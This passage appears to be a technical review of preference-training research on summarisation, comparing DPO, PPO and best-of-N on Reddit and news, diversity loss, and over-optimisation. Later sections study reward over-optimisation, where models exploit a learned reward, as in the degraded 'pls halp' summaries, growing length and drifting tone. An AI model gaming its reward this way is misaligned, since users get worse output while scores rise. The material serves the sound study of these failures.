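| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on average. On other datasets, the explicit model was better in more than 90% of the experiments. The difference was smallest for Gemma-7B, but with only three language models it is hard to say whether size was the reason.

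Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it separately on comparisons of summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit one on both. This is the most direct evidence that DPO's scoring transfers less well from Reddit to news, but it comes from one small model, and the researchers reported it only as a bar chart.

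They also tested on OpenAI's Reddit summaries after training Gemma-2B on chat data:

| Training data | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human judgements) | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| HH-RLHF (human judgements) | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's judgements) | 60.6% | 62.5% |

The implicit reward model did better in one of the three cases, but both kinds did badly. Guessing gives 50%, and labellers in OpenAI's data agreed with one another about 70% of the time. The training data mattered more than whether the reward was implicit or explicit.

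The training settings may have put DPO at a disadvantage on summaries. Lin and colleagues chose the settings on UltraFeedback and used them throughout. For DPO, they set β to 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the 2023 summarisation experiment. A smaller β lets the trained model move further from the reference model. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a larger β would have improved DPO's accuracy on news.

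Huang and colleagues' results partly support this. Their explicit reward models, trained on Reddit comparisons, were about as accurate on news as on their varied Reddit validation set, at 68.6% and 68.9% for the largest size. Equivalent DPO models were less accurate than the explicit ones on Reddit at all three sizes, with four training runs each, but the researchers did not report DPO's accuracy on news. They suspected that DPO's reward is harder to learn because DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to change a score, while an explicit reward model can do so through one output layer.

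### How a good writer can be a poor judge

The implicit reward measures how much preference training changed a summary's probability, but the model's output depends on the probability itself, which also reflects what the model learned before preference training. Suppose the SFT model gives a good summary of a news article a probability of 60% and a poor one 10%, and DPO training on Reddit shifts these to 55% and 12%. With β = 0.5, the implicit reward is −0.04 for the good summary and 0.09 for the poor one, so it ranks the poor summary higher, even though the model still writes the good one more than four times as often.

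A DPO model can therefore win more comparisons on news than a PPO model, as in 2023, even if its implicit reward is less accurate than an explicit one, as in 2024. The two tests also involve different summaries. Winning comparisons depends only on the summaries a model is most likely to write, while reward accuracy depends on how it ranks summaries by other models, including some it would almost never write.

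PPO also benefits only indirectly from a better reward model. During training, the summaries become less like the ones labellers compared, so a reward model that scores unfamiliar summaries accurately provides a better training signal. But this training uses only Reddit posts, so the reward model's accuracy on news matters only if someone uses it to score news summaries.

One such use is iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B on general instructions. After ordinary DPO, the model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4, corrected for length. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. Someone with Reddit preferences and unlabelled news articles could adapt a summariser in the same way, and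 these results suggest that an explicit reward model would be the better choice for scoring the summaries.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that a model can also judge answers well but fail to write them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it did not write any correct routes itself.

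This is possible because DPO's reward depends on the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. To score correct answers at least δ above incorrect ones, the model need not raise their total probability by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If the probability of a correct answer starts at one in a billion, the model will still almost never write one after a hundredfold increase. This counts against an earlier explanation of DPO's weakness, that its reward generalises poorly because the model must learn to write good answers to recognise them.

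Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for two answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may leave it unchanged for a paraphrase, or even lower it.

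To test this, they trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and three training runs for each. The explicit models were usually more accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated into another language, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming.

News articles differ from Reddit posts in both subject and wording. If wording is the main obstacle, an explicit reward model should lose less accuracy than DPO, as Lin and colleagues found. But Razin and colleagues did not test summaries, and the earlier result on news comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model, so it is uncertain how much worse DPO is at judging news summaries.

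## Supervised training, best-of-16 and RLHF compared, 2023 to 2024

Kirk and colleagues tested SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF on the same Reddit posts and news articles to find out which stage of training helps on new text. Best-of-16 won most often on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT, but all three performed worse on news by similar amounts. The reward model judged news almost as well as Reddit posts, so the decline probably came mainly from the model that writes the summaries. RLHF also made a model's summaries of the same text much more alike.

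### How the three methods differed

The experiment used LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. For SFT, the researchers trained it on 116,722 Reddit posts and their summaries. They trained the reward model on OpenAI's comparisons. The released training split has 92,858 pairs, more than the 64,832 reported in OpenAI's paper.

Best-of-16 drew its summaries from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.7, which worked better than 1.0. RLHF also started from the SFT model and used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, as OpenAI had. Training levelled off after about 250 steps of 256 summaries each (64,000 in total), whereas OpenAI had run PPO for a million summaries.

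To save computation, Kirk and colleagues trained only the last 20% of the layers in every model. For PPO, they saved more computation by using one network for both the summariser and the value function, although Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020 that separate networks reached a higher reward. The value function estimates the reward to expect for a summary, and PPO compares the actual reward with this estimate.

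RLHF's loss to best-of-16 is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues also found that labellers judged summaries from best-of-N and PPO about equally good when the two methods reached the same average reward. If that holds for LLaMA too, best-of-16 won because it found summaries with higher rewards, and a better PPO run might have matched it.

### Win rates on Reddit and news

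GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the reference summaries. All three methods had lower win rates on news than on Reddit. This drop, the generalisation gap, was the same for SFT and best-of-16 and similar for RLHF. RLHF was better than SFT at summarising news, but it was already better on Reddit, so the test did not show that RLHF transfers better.

Equal gaps can still reflect unequal losses of quality. If SFT fell from 40% to 20% and best-of-16 from 60% to 40%, SFT would lose 0.98 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and best-of-16 only 0.81. The preference-trained methods may therefore have held up slightly better than the gaps suggest. The difference would be small, though, and GPT-4 may also have rated SFT's news summaries too low, as the small check against human judges weakly suggested.

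The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly when the new data differ more from the training data. This claim is based on an instruction-following experiment. The methods had similar generalisation gaps on a fairly easy new test set, but RLHF's performance dropped much less than SFT's on a harder set of multi-step requests.

The summarisation results fit this pattern poorly. Moving from Reddit posts to news is also a large change, and Kirk and colleagues attributed the fall in win rates to the difficulty of that change. They did not separately measure how much each test set differed from the training data, so it is hard to tell whether the news results contradict their claim or the news test was too easy to show the effect.

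They also did not test LLaMA before fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the skill on news came from pretraining.

### Where the loss on news came from

Best-of-16 samples 16 summaries from the SFT model and uses a reward model to choose one, so either model could cause its win rate to fall on news. Kirk and colleagues argued that the SFT model was the cause. The win rates of best-of-16 and SFT fell by the same amount, whereas best-of-16's would have fallen further if the reward model had also become worse at choosing summaries.

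The researchers supported this with the reward model's accuracy on OpenAI's human comparisons, which was 75.8% on Reddit and 71.6% on news. Labellers had also agreed with each other less often on news, so the researchers thought the 4.2-point drop might be due to the news pairs being harder to judge rather than the reward model being less skilled on news.

GPT-4's results support the same conclusion. Its accuracy as a judge of OpenAI's comparisons fell by 6.2 points from Reddit to news. GPT-4 had no special training on the Reddit preferences, so such training can't explain the drop. If a reward model loses less accuracy than GPT-4, the change of dataset probably has little effect on it.

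The equal gaps are less conclusive, because the gain from best-of-N also depends on how much the summaries differ in quality. If quality and reward both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from choosing among 16 summaries is

gain = 1.77 × ρ × s

where ρ is the correlation between reward and true quality, s is the standard deviation of quality among the summaries, and 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. With ρ = 0.6 and s = 1.0, the gain is 1.06. If the reward model gets worse on news, so that ρ falls to 0.5, but the SFT model becomes more erratic and s rises to 1.2, the gain is still 1.06. The gap would then hide a real loss in the reward model.

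Such erratic writing is plausible on unfamiliar text, but nobody measured it here. The accuracy figures make it unlikely that the reward model lost much accuracy, but they come from summaries by OpenAI's older models. In best-of-16, the reward model must choose among 16 summaries by the same model, which is usually harder than choosing between summaries from different sources.

### How a reward model can beat the agreement between labellers

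The reward model's 71.6% accuracy on news is higher than the 66.9% rate at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other. The two figures cover different pairs of summaries, so this doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues, who treated agreement between labellers as a limit on accuracy.

The 66.9% figure covers only the hard pairs in which one model wrote both summaries at the same temperature. Stiennon and colleagues chose such pairs to keep differences between models from affecting the result. The released news comparisons that Kirk and colleagues used are more varied. Huang and colleagues counted seven pairings of summary sources in them.

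Agreement can depend heavily on which summaries are being compared. For Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers about 65% to 85% of the time. Agreement was lowest when the least proficient labellers compared two random outputs of one reinforcement learning model, and highest when the best labellers compared a supervised model's summary with the reference. If some of the seven pairings on news were easier to judge, both people and reward models would score higher on the full set than on the 2020 subset.

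The 66.9% figure also has a standard error of 4.3 points, so 71.6% is only about one standard error higher, and chance could explain the difference.

Even on identical pairs, a model can predict one labeller's choices better than another labeller can, because the second labeller also makes errors. Suppose that each labeller independently makes the majority's choice with probability q. Then

agreement between two labellers = q² + (1 − q)²

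Agreement of 66.9% between labellers gives q = 0.79, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeller 79% of the time, much more often than another labeller would.

That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, labellers always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and no model can beat 66.9%. The true limit lies between these figures. In OpenAI's data on news, the majority choice of several labellers matched another labeller's choice 74.5% of the time. This suggests a limit above 66.9%, but the 74.5% has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

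The reward model could therefore have reached its score without judging news better than people do. This weakens one step in Kirk and colleagues' argument, because the agreement rates do not set the limits they assumed. GPT-4's larger drop is better evidence that the news pairs were harder.

### Smaller changes within Reddit

Kirk and colleagues also trained models from OPT, another family of Meta language models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They tested these on the three splits of the Reddit data rather than on news, and applied each split to both the summaries for SFT and the comparisons for the reward model.

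| Split | Posts used for training | Posts held out | Training posts | Held-out test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Under 245 words | Longer posts | 58,770 | 3,250 |
| Sentiment | More negative half | More positive half | 58,361 | 3,277 |
| Relationships | r/relationships | All other forums | 63,324 | 3,014 |

At the largest model size, best-of-N again scored highest, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both familiar and held-out posts. RLHF did better than best-of-N at medium sizes, but best-of-N overtook it above 2.7 billion parameters. Best-of-N had a particular advantage here because the researchers drew 64 summaries per post instead of 16.

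Averaged over the three splits, best-of-N also had the smallest generalisation gap and SFT the largest. SFT had almost no gap on the sentiment and relationships splits, but the length split was harder. The length result is relevant to news because articles are much longer than Reddit posts. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps, and this trend was clearer for RLHF than for SFT.

However, these gaps averaged less than 0.1 points of reward, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means the higher-scoring summary would be preferred about 52% of the time instead of 50%. The ranking of the three methods by gap therefore rests on very small differences, and the shifts in the splits were probably too small to provide much evidence about transfer to news. The relationships split is the most encouraging, since a model trained on a single advice forum did nearly as well on posts from the others.

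The researchers' scoring method also favoured best-of-N and RLHF. They scored the summaries with another reward model instead of GPT-4. It had 6.7 billion parameters, and they had trained it on all the Reddit comparisons. (The main text calls it a LLaMA model, but the appendix describes an OPT model.) It learned from the same labellers as the reward models used in training, and about half its data were the same. If both had learned to overrate the same kind of summary, best-of-N and RLHF would score higher for producing it.

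The results for the smallest models are weak evidence about RLHF, because their reward models did little or no better than guessing. They predicted the labellers' choices 48% of the time at 125 million parameters, 50% at 350 million and 54% at 1.3 billion, where guessing would give 50%. Training all the layers instead of the last 20% raised these figures by only one or two points. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model had reached 67.5% on its Reddit pairs, so size alone does not explain the low accuracy.

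### Measuring variety

A model can win many comparisons by writing much the same summary every time. To test how much the summaries varied, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 from each model for each of 500 texts, at a temperature of 1, and applied three measures to these sets.

The first, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), concerns wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and the basic measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number. "Storm closes airport" and "storm shuts airport" together have six words, of which four are different, so the score for single words is 0.67. Longer texts score lower because they repeat more words, so EAD compares the number of different n-grams with the number expected at that length. The researchers averaged the scores for sequences of one to five words or tokens.

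The second measure compares the summaries' meanings. The Sentence-BERT model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. Sixteen copies of one summary score 0, and so would sixteen paraphrases if the embeddings captured meaning perfectly.

The third measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set scores higher if its sentences contradict each other more often and imply each other less often. *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, the slides of a conference talk by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, describes the three measures as covering diversity of form, of topic or content, and of logic. A higher score for diversity of logic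 is not always better, because two summaries of the same post that contradict each other can't both be accurate.

The researchers applied each measure, D, in two ways:

per-input diversity = average over the 500 texts of D(the 16 summaries of that text)

across-input diversity = D(one summary of each of the 500 texts)

A model that always writes the same good summary of a given text has almost no per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity can be high because the texts differ. Low across-input diversity is more worrying for a summariser because it can mean that the model uses stock phrases or produces similar content whatever the text is about.

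### Less variety after RLHF

With LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity of wording and meaning compared with SFT. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference. With OPT, per-input diversity fell on all three measures. These are the scores for the largest OPT models, averaged over the three Reddit splits:

| Measure | SFT, per input | RLHF, per input | SFT, across inputs | RLHF, across inputs | Best-of-N, across inputs |
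|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

An EAD score of 0.07 is close to the minimum, since sixteen identical summaries without repeated words would score about 1/16, or 0.06. The RLHF model therefore wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, even at a temperature that normally gives varied output.

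This lack of variety matters little to someone who wants one summary of an article, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledged, but it does matter to someone who wants to use the reward model again on news. Best-of-N needs varied summaries to choose from, so applying it to an RLHF model whose summaries barely vary would gain very little. The SFT model is a better starting point, even though a single summary from it is usually worse.

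Across inputs, the LLaMA model lost much less variety. The researchers still regarded the small drop as evidence of "mode collapse", a tendency to write in one style whatever the input. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, but its outputs varied in wording and meaning about as much as SFT's, or more, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop. PPO is probably the cause.

The OPT results support this only in part. At 1.3 billion parameters, RLHF scored 0.68 across inputs on the Sentence-BERT measure and SFT scored 0.73, but they were level at 6.7 billion, the largest size. This contradicts the paper's description of RLHF models as consistently less diverse on this measure. There is strong evidence here that RLHF reduces variety within one input, but the loss across inputs was small and did not appear in every model.

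### A stronger KL penalty

Since the SFT model writes varied summaries, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more of that variety, perhaps with some loss of quality. Kirk and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA with KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0.

Larger coefficients generally lowered the win rate, as expected, but they also lowered per-input diversity.

The training objective implies the opposite. Suppose the SFT model writes two summaries of a post equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With a coefficient of 1.0, the model that maximises the objective writes the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.05, it almost always does.

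The penalty for collapsing to one summary also grows with the coefficient. If the SFT model writes a certain summary once in a million attempts, a model that always writes it has a KL divergence of 13.8 on that text. The penalty is 0.7 points of reward at a coefficient of 0.05 and 13.8 points at 1.0, which is far more than a better summary is likely to add to the reward.

The result therefore probably reflects how PPO trained the models rather than the objective itself. PPO may have stopped far from the best solution, perhaps because settings that worked at a coefficient of 0.05 did not suit larger ones. The researchers offered no explanation and called for work on better ways to balance quality and variety. Repeating the experiment with several training runs at each coefficient, and with separate networks for the summariser and the value function, would show whether the effect is specific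 to this set-up.

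## What overfitting looks like during training

More training on preferences can make summaries worse. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO models on Reddit posts with different KL coefficients, so that some moved much further from the SFT model than others. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries. Moving a little way from the SFT model improved the summaries, but beyond a certain point labellers liked them less and less, even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

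The most extreme model had a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 for OpenAI's finished 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ends "pls halp", which exaggerates the Reddit habit of ending with a request for advice. The phrase "negatively effecting" appears repeatedly in the published examples. The researchers noted that these summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

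The reward model in this test was an early version, trained on few summaries of the kind that PPO produces. According to the published label counts, only about 2,600 of its 47,000 comparisons included a summary by a PPO model. For the final version, the researchers added about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from PPO models trained against the early one. Even so, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's title higher than the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time.

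### Three problems with one name

The fall in OpenAI's curve shows over-optimisation, in which the training objective improves while the summaries get worse, even on the kind of text the model trained on. Researchers also use "overfitting" to mean a rising loss on held-out preference pairs, or specialisation in the style of the training dataset. A model can have any one of these problems without the others.

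| Problem | Loss on held-out Reddit pairs | Win rate on new Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the preference pairs | Rises | May still rise | May still rise |
| Over-optimisation | May still fall | Falls | Unknown without a test |
| Specialisation in Reddit style | May still fall | Rises or holds steady | Falls, or rises less |

A rising loss can simply mean that the model has become too confident. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the two rewards in every pair differ by one point. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every difference to three points, the loss rises to 0.95, although the model ranks every pair as before and its summaries may be no worse.

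Detecting specialisation requires testing the model on other text. Karouzos and colleagues described large gaps between results on Reddit and news as "consistent with overfitting in-domain", but a gap at the end of training does not show that the news summaries got worse during training.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit posts

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They tested seven values of β for each method and model size, making 63 combinations.

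All three methods start from the same quantity, z, which is the implicit reward of the preferred summary minus that of the other. They differ in the loss they calculate from it:

DPO: −log σ(z)

IPO: (z − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − z)

| z | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling however large z becomes. SLiC's loss is zero once a pair's z reaches 1, so that pair no longer affects training. IPO's loss rises again when z exceeds 1, which pushes z back towards 1.

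β determines how much the probabilities must change to reach a given z. Reaching z = 1 means changing the ratio between the two summaries' probabilities by a factor of about 7 when β = 0.5, and about 485 million when β = 0.05. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its reference.

After supervised fine-tuning, each model trained on the preference pairs for one epoch, a single pass through the data. At several points during training and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own summaries.

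For every method, the win rate rose and then fell as weaker constraints let the KL divergence increase. During training, most runs with a weak constraint did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing.

A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates. The learning rate only reached its full value at update 150, so these models got worse for most of the time they trained at the full rate. A lower learning rate might well have moved the peak, so the 25% figure may not hold for other training runs.

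With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the peak in any one run could be noise. But the peaks cluster near the start of the epoch, and noise would scatter them across it. The researchers also saw the hump when they trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on chat data with DPO and SLiC.

Overfitting was worst in small models. The 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest win rates and moved furthest from its reference model, and its performance began to decline almost at once. IPO overfitted least, as its loss function would suggest, and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. DPO and SLiC behaved much like each other. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger models, so it is unclear whether overfitting lessens further with size.

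### A formula for the hump

Earlier work on RLHF had fitted a simple curve to the relationship between quality and KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that it also fitted their win rates:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d. It is zero at

d = exp( a/b − 1 )

and it is positive below that value and negative above it, so the curve has one peak, with a height of b × d. Because R is 0 when d is 0, it is easiest to read it as the gain over the SFT model. These are the values for a = 15 and b = 6, with R in percentage points of win rate. The constants are made up for illustration.

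| KL divergence | d | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 26.9 (peak) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 20.2 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

More than half of the possible gain comes from the first unit of KL divergence, and stopping somewhat before the peak loses little of it. The position of the peak depends strongly on b. If b were 7.5 instead of 6, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 7.4. A developer therefore can't assume that the best KL divergence for one model is also the best for another.

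It is also not safe to apply a KL value from one optimisation method to another. OpenAI's PPO model had a larger KL divergence from the SFT model than best-of-N did when their summaries were about equally good.

The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve, but not this particular equation over others.

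### Why the loss gives little warning

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data stops falling. This works poorly for DPO. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss didn't predict the win rate any better.

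In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) likewise call early stopping on validation loss unreliable, because the loss only loosely tracks the quality of what a model writes. The loss is calculated from summaries already in the dataset, and the model may now write quite different ones.

DPO also often makes even the preferred summaries less probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that this apparent warning sign was not a problem in itself. Win rates rose at first as the preferred summaries became less probable, and fell only after their probability had dropped further. Some movement away from these summaries seems to be necessary for improvement, but the DPO loss does little to control which other outputs become more probable.

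### Probability on summaries that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain one preference for the first response over the second, one for the second over the first, and no comparisons involving the third.

The total DPO loss is −log σ(z) − log σ(−z), which is lowest when z is 0. If the reference model gives the first two responses equal probability, z is 0 for any model that also gives them equal probability, however small. The table shows an example in which the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%.

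| | First response | Second response | Third response | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1.39 | 2.16 |

All three models have the lowest possible loss, although model B nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. Under PPO with β = 0.5, the KL penalty would subtract 1.08 points from model B's reward. PPO would also sample the third response and have the reward model score it, although that score could be wrong.

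In the general proof, each comparison is a row of numbers, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the other and 0 for everything else. The loss depends on the model only through the differences in log-probability that these rows define. In the example the rows are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so subtracting the same amount from the log-probabilities of the first two responses doesn't change the loss. Raising the probability of the third response then brings the total back to 1. Together, these changes turn the reference model into model B.

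When some responses are missing from the preference data, a model can sometimes shift probability to them without raising its training loss. Infinitely many models then share the lowest loss while giving probability to responses that nobody compared. Contradictory preferences can allow this shift, and they are not rare in summarisation, since OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

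The proof assumes that training can set each probability independently. A real network starts from the SFT model, and each update changes many probabilities together, so it may never reach anything like model B. The researchers tested this by training a small network on three demonstrations and one preference pair, in a toy problem with 27 possible outputs, each a series of three choices among three options. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to outputs outside the preference pair at each of three values of β. Repeated DPO runs also gave noticeably different results, as expected if many solutions have the same loss.

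News articles are an extreme case of the same problem, because the Reddit data contains no summaries of them. PPO training also leaves them out, since it samples and scores only summaries of Reddit posts.

### Growing length

Length is the easiest sign of over-optimisation to measure. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and others in which DPO models wrote longer and longer responses throughout training, although their win rates stopped improving at some point. To examine this on Reddit posts, they sampled summaries from each model and fitted a straight line through the origin:

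log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = γ × length of y + error

The left side is the implicit reward divided by β, and γ is its average increase for each extra unit of length. The researchers then calculated R², the share of the variation in the left side that length explains. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and higher under a strong KL constraint than under a weak one. They hypothesise that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or is tightly constrained.

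This is plausible, but part of the correlation would arise even if training never rewarded length. The logarithm for a whole summary is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. When the trained model writes the summary, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the model tends to produce tokens that training made more probable. Longer summaries therefore tend to have larger sums. Comparing summaries by their average logarithm per token would help separate the two effects.

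Penalising length did not stop over-optimisation, so length is not its only cause. With a length correction added to DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

### Neutral tone

A less obvious sign of overfitting may be that summaries lose their emotional tone. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on Reddit posts and news articles with a clearly positive or negative tone. They scored the sentiment of the summaries with a classifier and took low variance in the scores as a sign that the summaries had drifted towards neutral.

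| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Low variance alone doesn't show that summaries are neutral, since a set of equally angry summaries would also have low variance. But three annotators who read 50 pairs also found the RLHF summaries more neutral, with an average expressiveness of 2.1 compared with 3.4 for SFT.

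The researchers blame the KL penalty, arguing that it suppresses rare words, which often carry emotion. Variance fell as the penalty's coefficient rose, both here and in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), where the same group reported variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three coefficients.

This explanation conflicts with what the penalty does. The penalty measures distance from the SFT model, which had the most varied sentiment of all, so it doesn't discourage a rare word if the trained model uses it as often as the SFT model does. If the SFT model writes an emotional and a neutral summary equally often, and the reward model scores the neutral one 0.1 points higher, the model that maximises the PPO objective writes the neutral summary 88% of the time with a coefficient of 0.05, 73% with 0.1 and 62% with 0.2. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more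 emotion, but the experiments found the opposite.

The other evidence comes from tracing how each part of the PPO objective affected emotional words during training. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* attributes about 82% of the suppression to the KL penalty, and the multilingual paper attributes 62% to it. But in the table behind the 82%, the positive and negative shares add up to 1 separately for each part of the objective, so the figure seems to mean that 82% of the penalty's own effect was negative, not that the penalty caused 82% of all suppression. By the same measure, the reward model's effect was 58% negative, and the effect of PPO's limit on update size was 75% negative.

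The penalty also doesn't easily explain the direction of the effect. It lowers a word's probability mainly where training has already raised it above the SFT level. If the penalty was making emotional words less likely, something else must have been making them more likely, and the summaries should not have ended up more neutral than the SFT model's.

The best evidence for the researchers' view is the effect of their remedy. Weakening the penalty by 30% on emotional words only raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and weakening it by 50% raised it to 0.167. But a fault in the training set-up that made a stronger penalty push the model away from SFT would produce the same result. Kirk and colleagues had also found that larger coefficients reduced variety, contrary to what the objective implies, so PPO training may often go wrong at such settings. That can't be the whole explanation, because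 the DPO models showed the same trend.

There is fair evidence that preference training made these summaries more neutral, but weak evidence that the KL penalty was the reason. The reward model is a simpler explanation, since it would favour neutral summaries if the labellers did. A run with no KL penalty, and a measurement of how far each model moved from SFT, would greatly help to determine whether the penalty was responsible.

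Neither paper tests transfer, because the researchers trained their models on both Reddit posts and news articles. A neutral tone is also less of a fault in news summaries, so a drift towards it could harm a summary of an anguished Reddit post but go unnoticed in a summary of a budget vote.

### Importance sampling as a remedy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace over-optimisation to a restraint in the DPO loss that fades during training. Let ρ be z divided by β. While ρ is small, the loss for a pair is approximately

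0.69 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the other, and the squared term penalises movement away from the reference model. The squared term would act as a KL penalty if the model in training had written both summaries. In offline training, however, the summaries come from the reference model or another source. As the model moves away from the reference model, the squared term therefore constrains it only on summaries that it now seldom writes.

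The remedy multiplies the loss for each pair by an importance weight:

w = ( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) × ( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) )

If the model has become half as likely to write each of the two summaries, the pair counts for a quarter of its original weight. If it has become a tenth as likely, the pair counts for a hundredth. The weights make the old pairs stand in for new ones that the current model might have written. A few pairs can get enormous weights, so the researchers cap them. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which is probably a misprint for the smaller.)

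Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts over two epochs, with three values of β. A larger reward model, trained on human comparisons, supplied the preferences and later judged the summaries. With the weakest constraint, β = 0.01, ordinary DPO and most of the existing remedies over-optimised. For the methods without importance weights, win rates peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, much as they had for the Pythia models.

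The weighted version kept improving or held steady. At β = 0.01, its KL divergence levelled off at about 30. With a stronger constraint, it reached a higher KL divergence than the other methods and won more often. Its best setting won about 92% of comparisons. The weighting works rather like automatic early stopping because, as the training summaries become less probable, their weights and the resulting updates shrink towards zero.

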